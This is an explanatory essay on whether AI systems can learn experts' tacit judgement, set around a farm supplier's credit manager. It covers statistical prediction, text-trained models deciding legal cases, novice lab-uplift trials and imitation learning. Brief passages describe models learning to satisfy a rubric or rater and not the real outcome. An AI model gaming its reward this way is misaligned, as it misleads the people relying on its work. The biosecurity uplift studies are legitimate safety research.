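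In most of these studies the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience made little or no difference to how well they did against it. Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts reliably beat the formula and couldn't find one, since the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to use a simple formula and accept its answer.

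### A formula that copies the judge

Meehl's formulas mostly learned from outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried something closer to copying the manager: he fitted a formula to the experts' judgements without telling it who had been right. The formula was linear, which means that it multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted judgement = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

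For the manager, x₁ might be days late, x₂ the number of past late payments and x₃ the acreage. Standard regression finds the weights, b₁ and so on, that bring the formula's answers as close as possible to hers.

Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on personality test profiles of 11 scores. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted their ratings from the scores. He then measured how well the ratings and the formulas' predictions correlated with the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. This was a small improvement on a poor performance, but 86 per cent of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to.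 The share was still 86 per cent when Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, and it was 72 per cent when he fitted them to only 86 patients.

A model of the manager's decisions can be more accurate than the manager herself because people are inconsistent. If she sees the same file on a quiet morning and again at the end of a bad day, she may give two different answers. The file hasn't changed, so the difference between her answers is unrelated to whether the farmer will pay. It is random error, which can only lower her accuracy. Fitting one set of weights to hundreds of her decisions averages out these errors and keeps what is consistent in her approach.

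The price is that a linear formula loses any subtle pattern in her thinking that adding up weighted facts can't express. Goldberg used an equation that sets the loss against the gain:

accuracy of judge = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of formula = G·Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, and Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's judgements. G is how closely those two formulas agree. C is the correlation between what the formulas leave unexplained in the judgements and in the outcomes, so it is positive if the judge has picked up a real pattern too subtle for the formulas to capture.

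For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The judge's first term is 0.77 of that, or 0.24, and the second term adds back about 0.05. The psychologists had some insight that the formula missed, but they lost more accuracy by applying their usual approach inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein report that a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth strongly supported both the general finding and the importance of inconsistency in explaining it.

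Averaging several people's judgements also cancels random error. The combined judgement of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35, better than the average formula, and fitting a formula to the combined judgement didn't improve it.

### Almost any sensible weights will do

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested the natural reading of Goldberg's result, which is that the formula had captured what each expert knew about how much each fact matters. To build formulas without this knowledge, he and Bernard Corrigan put all the facts on a common scale, made sure each counted in the right direction, and chose the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried equal weights. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, averaged over the judges or the random formulas where there were several.

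| Task | Judges | Formula copying each judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

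Random weights did about as well as the ones copied from experts, and equal weights did better in every task, so the experts' weights added very little. People were still needed to choose the facts and decide whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that success depends on choosing the right variables, which people do well, and after that only on knowing "how to add", which they do badly.

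Dawes's clearest illustration is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined their biopsies, scored various features, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but the doctors' scores for the separate features did when a regression formula combined them. The doctors had the expertise to see what mattered in the tissue, but they combined that information poorly.

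In a study close to the manager's own work, Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the time on average, and formulas built to copy their judgements were right 72 per cent of the time, which looked like a rare case of experts beating the formulas. Goldberg reanalysed the data after adjusting some ratios with very skewed values and found that 72 per cent of the formulas beat the officers they copied. Dawes points out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, was enough to get 80 per cent right; only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

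However, a simple formula needs well-chosen facts. Linear formulas work best when a higher value of each fact points toward the same outcome regardless of the other facts. For a supplier with both wheat and dairy customers, "days late since the customer's main income arrived" meets this condition, but "days late" does not. Someone who understands farming has to think of the better measure, though adding up the facts is easy after that.

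### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the most famous objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 0.84 probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but someone then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but there are many different rare facts, and together they may affect a good number of cases.

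Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that it justifies much in practice. An expert and the formula are equally accurate in the cases where they agree. If experts were usually right when they disagreed, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. They aren't, so their disagreements must tend to be mistakes. Experts remember the times when overriding the formula would have prevented an error and forget the times when it would have caused one.

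This arithmetic covers every kind of disagreement between expert and formula, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Many disagreements arise because experts weigh the same facts inconsistently, not because they deliberately make an exception. Experts might be right about real broken-leg cases but lose that advantage through inconsistency in other cases. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement, and they suggested that experts should override a formula only when the reason is very clear.

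Later studies of overrides broadly fit that advice. In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figure. In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecast, whereas small ones often made it worse, perhaps because people make large changes when they have definite news and small ones when they are tinkering. Raising a forecast was also much less likely to improve it than lowering it. But in criminal justice, Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent found in 2018 that correctional staff who changed offenders' scores on a standard risk assessment made its predictions of reoffending less accurate.

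According to Grove and Meehl, a broken leg differs from most supposed exceptions because nobody can doubt that the leg is broken and everybody knows what follows from it. Hail that flattens a farmer's uninsured crop comes close to meeting both conditions, but the manager's feeling about the way Pryce talked does not. Dunn's early phone call is somewhere in between, since he certainly rang but the link with payment is only her impression. If the supplier recorded such calls for a few years, it could measure the link and add the calls to the formula instead of making exceptions for them.

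### Whose judgement is worth copying?

Klein, who had spent his career documenting the skill of people such as fire commanders, and Daniel Kahneman, who had documented errors of intuition, tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted that expert intuition is the recognition of patterns learned from experience, and that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise describe a consensus that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

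Nurses and fire commanders usually meet both conditions. People who pick individual stocks or forecast politics decades ahead don't, however experienced they are, because the available cues predict almost nothing. Confidence doesn't distinguish the two groups, since a lucky guess and a skilled judgement can feel the same to the person making them.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. The manager could make a milder version of this mistake. If she refuses Pryce diesel and he can't get his harvest in, he won't pay what he already owes, and she will feel she was right about him.

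Her record may also make her judgement look better than it is. If 95 of every 100 farmers she waits for pay in September, but 94 of every 100 would have paid whoever she had chosen, her judgement has added very little. Kahneman and Klein use the approval of personal loans as an example of work that algorithms should take over, because defaults are few and hard to predict, and consistency matters more than insight. Their argument depends on having the right variables, many similar cases and conditions that don't change much. A farm supplier with a few hundred customers and no record of phone calls may have none of these.

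Skill also varies within one person's job. Auditors, for example, can be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. The manager may be good at predicting who will pay this autumn, which she finds out within months, but poor at predicting which farms will still be in business in ten years. A supplier that copied all her judgements would copy the poor predictions along with the good ones.

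Where reliable outcomes exist, it is usually better to learn from them than from a judge. Goldberg proposed copying judges for situations where outcomes are unavailable. In his data, the best linear formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, while the typical copy of a psychologist reached 0.31. Without outcomes, it is hard to choose whom to copy. The psychologists whose judgements a formula could predict most closely were no more accurate than the rest. Formulas copying those who agreed most with the group did about as well as the group's average, while formulas copying those who agreed least did either much better or much worse. Combining several judges is safer, but it won't remove a mistake they share. If everyone in the credit office wrongly treats tenant farmers as bad risks, a formula that copies their average judgement will do the same, and more consistently than they do.

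## How much can a model learn from text alone, and what does trial and error add?

The formulas that beat clinicians could use only facts that somebody had chosen and measured. A language model doesn't need anyone to do this, because it learns from whatever people have written. If practitioners' writing reflects enough of their judgement, a model might learn that judgement by reading. Otherwise, the main alternative is to let it try things and see what happens.

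### The octopus argument

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They define meaning as the link between an expression and what the speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language, and text contains only the expression.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and write to each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that it's a great idea without knowing what a coconut is.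 Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with a few sticks. The octopus can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything, so it has no useful answer.

Bender and Koller tried the islander's plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nonsense back. Current models give sensible advice about bears, partly because they were trained on far more text than the octopus had. That doesn't settle whether they understand the words, but the supplier doesn't need to know. The limit that matters for the credit office is that a model can learn from text only about things that leave some trace in it. The octopus had only two people's letters, and neither person had ever written about fighting a bear.

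### What writing leaves out

People write for readers who already know most of the background. When the manager emails the driver "leave Dunn till September", she doesn't mention the harvest, because he already knows about it. Published writing has similar gaps. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI describes laboratories that can't repeat another team's experiment until they fly in one of its members to show them where to kick the machine. This is only an anecdote, but it fits what Collins found among the laser builders.

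Text contains much more than explanations. People also argue, correct each other's drafts, ask for help and keep notes on cases, and what they write depends on judgement they never state. Suppose a thousand credit managers leave short notes on their customers' files, such as "70 days, wheat, will wait" or "70 days, dairy, account stopped". No single note states the rule that dairy farmers get less time, but a model trained to predict the next words will do better once it has learned it. The model might also find patterns across districts that no individual manager has seen.

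Bender and Koller accept that a collection of passages paired with questions and correct answers contains more than bare text, and that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from it.

The credit managers' notes would still leave out how a farmer sounded on the phone, and other writing can be misleading. When the manager refuses Pryce, her letter will truthfully say that his account is more than 60 days late, but Dunn's account is also that late. A model that read all her refusal letters would learn that she sticks to the policy.

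### What judges write and what they do

Judges' published opinions may mislead in the same way. Posner and Saran tested this in *Judge AI* (2026) with an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 students. Each participant decided an appeal by a military commander whom a tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes. In some versions the commander regretted the war and had worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the tribunal. Neither attitude was supposed to matter legally. The file also contained a precedent, an earlier ruling on the same point of law, which supported upholding the conviction in half the versions and overturning it in the rest.

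The judges upheld the conviction more often when the commander was unsympathetic, and the precedent made no significant difference to them. The students followed the precedent and ignored his character. Posner and Saran gave each of the four versions of the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 25 times, and its decisions resembled the students'. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the commander was sympathetic but the precedent supported conviction. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while 91 per cent of the students and 40 per cent of the judges did.

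Yet none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o had learned the official account of judging, in which judges apply well-defined rules and have little discretion. They doubt that further training on published opinions would help, because the opinions leave out the influence of sympathy, which the model would need to learn.

Instructions didn't help much either. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider sympathy too, it acknowledged the commander's good deeds but dismissed them as irrelevant. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it said 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version of the case. It also upheld the conviction when told to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules. Sympathy did affect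 its answers when it was asked to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar. But Posner and Saran report that it approved of the conviction more often when the commander was sympathetic, the reverse of what the judges did.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models and settings, and the results of 12 runs were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The model could read all the documents in full in eight of the runs, three of which showed a sympathy effect like the judges' and one of which showed the opposite. Posner and Saran think GPT-4o may have missed the signs of sympathy because it had to work from summaries of the longest documents. This seems doubtful, since those signs were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it received unaltered.

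Federal judges rarely hear war crimes appeals. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) therefore tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a more ordinary case, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car crash, and her pain, disfigurement and similar losses came to $750,000. The judge had to decide whether to apply Kansas law, which capped such damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which had no cap. Some participants sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the crash happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which uses a vaguer test and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both the driver and the passenger lived.

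GPT-5 gave the answer the experimenters counted as correct in all 200 runs, whereas the judges gave it 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy for either side did not affect the answers of GPT-5 or the judges. But the judges applied the cap in only 31 per cent of cases, while the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. The judges departed further from the expected rate under South Dakota's test. That test arguably permits either answer, so some of their "errors" may have been legitimate judgement.

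GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models also tended to avoid the cap. They could have learned this from text, since objections to such caps are easy to find in print and fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, however, followed the law every time. Their developers may have trained them more heavily towards answers that a marker would count as correct, but we can't tell from the experiment whether that is the reason.

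It is hard to say whether the judges or GPT-4o decided better. In the war crimes study, Posner and Saran lean towards the judges because GPT-4o decided like students, who aren't qualified for the job. But students could be worse than judges overall and still be better at ignoring something the law treats as irrelevant. The credit manager finds out in September whether she was right about Dunn, but no later event shows whether these cases were decided correctly. The small sample also makes the judges' behaviour uncertain. Oddly, they upheld the sympathetic commander's conviction more often when the precedent was against it. The experiments do suggest that models have learned how judges say they decide, which differs from how these judges decided.

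### Written advice and hands-on skill

A model that has learned a great deal from text may still be unable to teach a practical skill in writing. Biosecurity researchers study this because models might help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article one of the researchers wrote for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. But answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a beginner do it.

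Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly gave about half of them access to the best language models of the time as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance on five biology tasks, over eight weeks of four-hour sessions. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference wasn't statistically significant.

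The models did seem to help with parts of the work. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a model, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes only that a large effect is unlikely.

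Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn things like what healthy cells look like better by watching someone than by reading. Polanyi would have expected this. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor.

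Tacit knowledge wasn't the only obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that newer models' advice was more accurate. Some of what looked like a limit of text in 2025 was therefore a limit of the models used. The participants' skill in using the models also mattered. METR notes that 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work, so the models had only the participants' descriptions of it.

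Models helped beginners much more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Beginners can use a model's answer to a written question as it stands, but in the lab they still have to carry out the procedure and may not notice when it has gone wrong.

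### Learning from experience

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton give a different argument against relying on text in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models trained on human writing are running out of good new material and can't easily get beyond what people already know. They want AI systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over long periods, with rewards that come from the world.

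They object to training in which a person scores an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. An expert can rate a model's cake recipe by reading it, but the taste of the cake is better evidence. A model that learns only from the expert's ratings will never discover a good recipe that the expert would have dismissed. Likewise, a model that learned to please the credit manager would learn nothing from the farmers she was wrong to refuse.

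Their example of success is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for proving mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by working with software that checks whether a proof is valid.

Developers already train current models, including GPT-5 and those in the next experiment, partly through reinforcement learning, so these models' scores don't show what text alone can teach. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which neither the judging experiments nor the laboratory trial did.

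### Choosing the next experiment

Scientists call the sense of which experiments are worth running "research taste", and many think people learn it only through years of practice. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data for a language model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. In each task, the model under test plays a researcher who decides what to try and draws conclusions from the results. It isn't allowed to write the experiment code. A separate agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports back, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for skill at choosing experiments.

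For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts used the same coding agent as the models, but designed and interpreted their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Both the models and the experts could use one advanced AI chip for up to 40 hours.

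The measure is how efficiently a researcher uses the chip:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. They then average over six attempts per task and over the tasks.

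Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the experimental computing of the best expert attempt. Each of its attempts cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert's. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has risen more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

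This is strong evidence that a model can acquire some of the judgement people associate with long practice. The experts still did some things better. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. When the researchers had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, it found many new combinations of known methods and some modified methods, but no wholly new components. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so this result doesn't distinguish them from the AI systems.

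TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, and its tasks are unusually easy to check. The researcher usually gets a reliable score within ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn made four of the tasks messier by withholding the score and the explanation of how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score. Both models partly made up for the missing score by building their own tests, and Opus 5.0 often used public data that it guessed would resemble the hidden test.

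### Proposing research without trying it

Models look much weaker when they have to propose research without running experiments. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers measured how closely these resembled papers that people published in 2026, using the papers' resemblance to one another as the benchmark. On average, the proposals reached about 26 per cent of that benchmark in the literature they cited and 18 per cent in their ideas.

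The agents often identified a problem that people were working on but proposed a different solution. For example, one 2026 paper addressed a model that wasted time loading different parts of itself into memory. The paper's solution was to retrain the component that chooses the parts so that it would reuse recent ones more often. An agent working on the same problem proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need next.

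Some of this gap between problems and approaches would appear with any group of researchers, because an approach is more specific than a problem. In one area, 28 per cent of the human papers shared a problem with another human paper, but only 4 per cent shared an approach. Agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, worked on assigned topics in that area. Their proposals matched 1.8 per cent of the human papers on problems and 0.1 per cent on approaches, a steeper drop than among people. The match rates for Meta's Llama 4 Scout stayed nearer to a third of the human level throughout.

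Resemblance to human papers is a poor measure of a proposal's quality by itself, because an idea that nobody else had could also be good. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers assess 192 documents without knowing which came from AI. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points below the human papers for presentation but 20 points below for expected success. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest on expected success, which suggests that most of them weren't good ideas that researchers had missed. General models also do poorly at ranking other people's research ideas.

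Being able to try things out may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did well and the agents in IdeaTaste, which couldn't, did badly. But IdeaTaste mostly tested small or cheap models, and none as strong as Opus 5.5, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference comes from feedback.

### Why checkable results matter

Trial and error needs many attempts and a score for each one. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, and the result is hard to dispute. Software tests can also score attempts quickly, though a bad program can pass them. In such fields a model can make millions of attempts, fail at most of them and still improve, because each failure takes little time and does little harm.

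Most practical judgement is harder to score. If nobody can tell for years whether a decision was good, the developer has to rely on a reviewer's opinion or a rubric, and the model learns to satisfy that instead. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Models did worse in TasteVal when they no longer had a score, which fits this view, but their success in building their own tests suggests that the boundary between the two kinds of task can move.

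Farm credit falls in between. The supplier can check whether Dunn paid, but it has only a few hundred customers and one harvest a year. A model that began by guessing would need many years to learn much, and each bad guess could leave the supplier with an unpaid bill or a farmer without diesel for the combine. The supplier could let the model practise on simulated farmers, but the simulation would be only as accurate as its builders' understanding of real ones. The supplier does, however, have nineteen years of the manager's decisions, which a model could study without putting anyone's harvest at risk.

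## How does learning from behaviour work, and what can it miss?

Machine learning researchers use the term "demonstrations" for records like the manager's past decisions, and have several ways of training a model on them. The model can copy what she did, or make its own decisions and have her correct them. It can also try to infer what she was aiming at, either from her decisions or from her choices between pairs of answers. Each method has its own weaknesses, but they all share one that matters a great deal to the credit office: the manager knew things about Dunn and Pryce that aren't in their files.

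### Copying decisions

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats copying as prediction. Each training example pairs a situation, s, with the action the expert took, a. The model gives every possible action a probability, written π(a | s), and training makes the expert's actual choices as probable as possible. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, write this as finding the model that minimises

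log-loss = sum, over all recorded decisions, of log(1 / π(a | s))

If the model assigned a probability of 0.9 to what the manager did, that case adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it assigned only 0.1, the case adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes count heavily. Language models learn to predict text in the same way, with the writer as the expert.

Goldberg's formulas took a similar approach to copying psychologists' judgements, but each patient was a separate case. Copying gets harder when one decision affects the next.

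### Why small errors add up

Suppose the model runs Dunn's account all season, sending reminders and setting limits every week, rather than deciding once about his diesel. One week it sends a solicitor's letter that the manager would never have sent. Dunn takes offence and stops ringing. The manager never put a customer in this position, so her records contain no such case, and the model is now more likely to make another mistake.

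*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how one mistake by the copier can lead to many more. Let e be the chance that the copier makes a mistake in a situation the expert would meet, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the copier would make about eT of them. But the first mistake can come at any step, with a chance of about e each time, and in the worst case the copier gets every later step wrong too, which is up to T more mistakes. The worst-case total is therefore of order eT². With an error rate of 1 per cent and 20 weekly decisions, eT is 0.2 mistakes and eT² is 4.

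If the model makes only one decision about each farmer, T is 1 and the two figures are the same. Compounding matters for an agent that manages accounts, but much less for a program that answers yes or no.

### Letting the expert correct the learner

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
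3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

The manager would now have to say how to treat Dunn just after a solicitor's letter has arrived. With enough rounds, the extra cost falls from order eT² to order ueT. Here e is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the manager can put things right with an apology, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the letter has driven Dunn away permanently, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

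Later work has made plain copying look better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed copying with the log-loss above, where earlier analyses had mostly counted right and wrong answers. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate models to choose from, they proved that

extra cost ≤ a constant × T × log|Π| / n

which grows with T, not T². The proof assumes that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that one model handles every step. Under these conditions no method of correction can do better in general, if the cost is the number of complete demonstrations. When Foster and colleagues trained copiers on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make them worse.

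An expert's time is a more natural measure, and by that measure correction can do better than copying. Li and Zhang counted the individual situations an expert has to label, and proved that correction needs fewer of them when mistakes are easy to recover from and a correction doesn't take much more of the expert's time than a recorded decision. On several simulated robot tasks, their correction method matched or beat copying with half as many labels. They too assumed that some candidate model matches the expert. Without that assumption, errors grow with the length of the task again, even under log-loss, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). The assumption fails in the credit office, because no model given only the files can match a manager who also gets information by telephone.

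Physical skills are harder still to copy because a robot's movements vary continuously, so a copier is almost never exactly right. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic copier's errors can then grow exponentially with T, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. The copier can avoid this by committing to several movements at a time, or by learning from demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the system may be unstable, like a bicycle at walking pace, no method that learns only by watching the expert is guaranteed to avoid it.

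How the expert makes corrections may matter too. *Projected Distillation* (2026) analyses training in which a teacher corrects a model's own written answers. Errors grow in proportion to the answer's length when the teacher makes small edits, but with the square of the length when the teacher rewrites the whole answer. If that also holds for letters, the manager should change only the two bad sentences in the model's draft.

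### Inferring the goal

A model trained to copy how the manager treats wheat growers doesn't learn why she waits for them, so it has no basis for deciding what to do about a dairy farmer. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to supply the reason by finding a reward that would explain her behaviour.

In Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

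reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

For the manager, the features might be money recovered by October, years the customer stays, and hours spent chasing payment. The algorithm looks for weights on these features under which her decisions make sense, and the model then learns to make decisions that score well under those weights. The same weights could lead to different decisions in a dairy district, as the supplier wants.

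Many rewards explain the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly favours the expert's behaviour over the alternatives. A later method, maximum entropy, allows for some mistakes by assuming that people are more likely to choose better actions, with a probability proportional to the exponential of each action's value.

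More varied cases can narrow down which goal explains the manager's decisions. "Recover the money this autumn" and "keep the customer for ten years" both explain why she waits for Dunn, but they lead to different decisions about a promising young farmer who probably can't pay until next year. If the manager's records contain no such farmer, the model may learn the wrong goal, and nobody will notice until one applies. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes researchers having this problem when they moved a learned reward to a new setting.

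Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a deeper ambiguity that extra cases can't remove. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Any goal at all fits the manager's decisions if she pursues it in a suitably odd way. For example:

- She has no goals and just does what she does.
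- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants to ruin the supplier, but always picks the worst way of going about it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these explanations out, because they are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. Separating goals from mistakes takes extra assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and those assumptions can't come from the behaviour alone.

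The supplier could have this problem with tenant farmers. Suppose the manager refuses them more often than their payments justify. Her decisions would be the same whether she was making a mistake, which a better model should correct, or avoiding disputes with their landlords, which the model should also do.

People recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share the necessary assumptions. A language model has probably picked up many of these assumptions from text, and could make a fair guess about the tenants. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the guess would rest on what other people have written as well as what the manager did.

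### Learning from comparisons

The manager may be unable to say what makes a good refusal letter, or to score one out of ten, but still be able to say which of two she would rather send. Preference learning uses choices of this kind. A model gives each letter a score, r, and training fits the scores to her choices with the formula

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

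where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error rate. If two letters have the same score, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that she picks either one. A lead of one point makes it 73 per cent, and two points 88 per cent. Reinforcement learning can then train a second model to write letters that score highly. Developers train chatbots in much the same way.

This suits tacit judgement well because the expert never has to give a reason. But the formula assumes that she makes mistakes at random, and less often when the letters differ a lot. If she always picks the gentler letter, even when it leaves Pryce unsure whether she has refused him, the model will learn that she wants vagueness.

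### Learning the wrong cue

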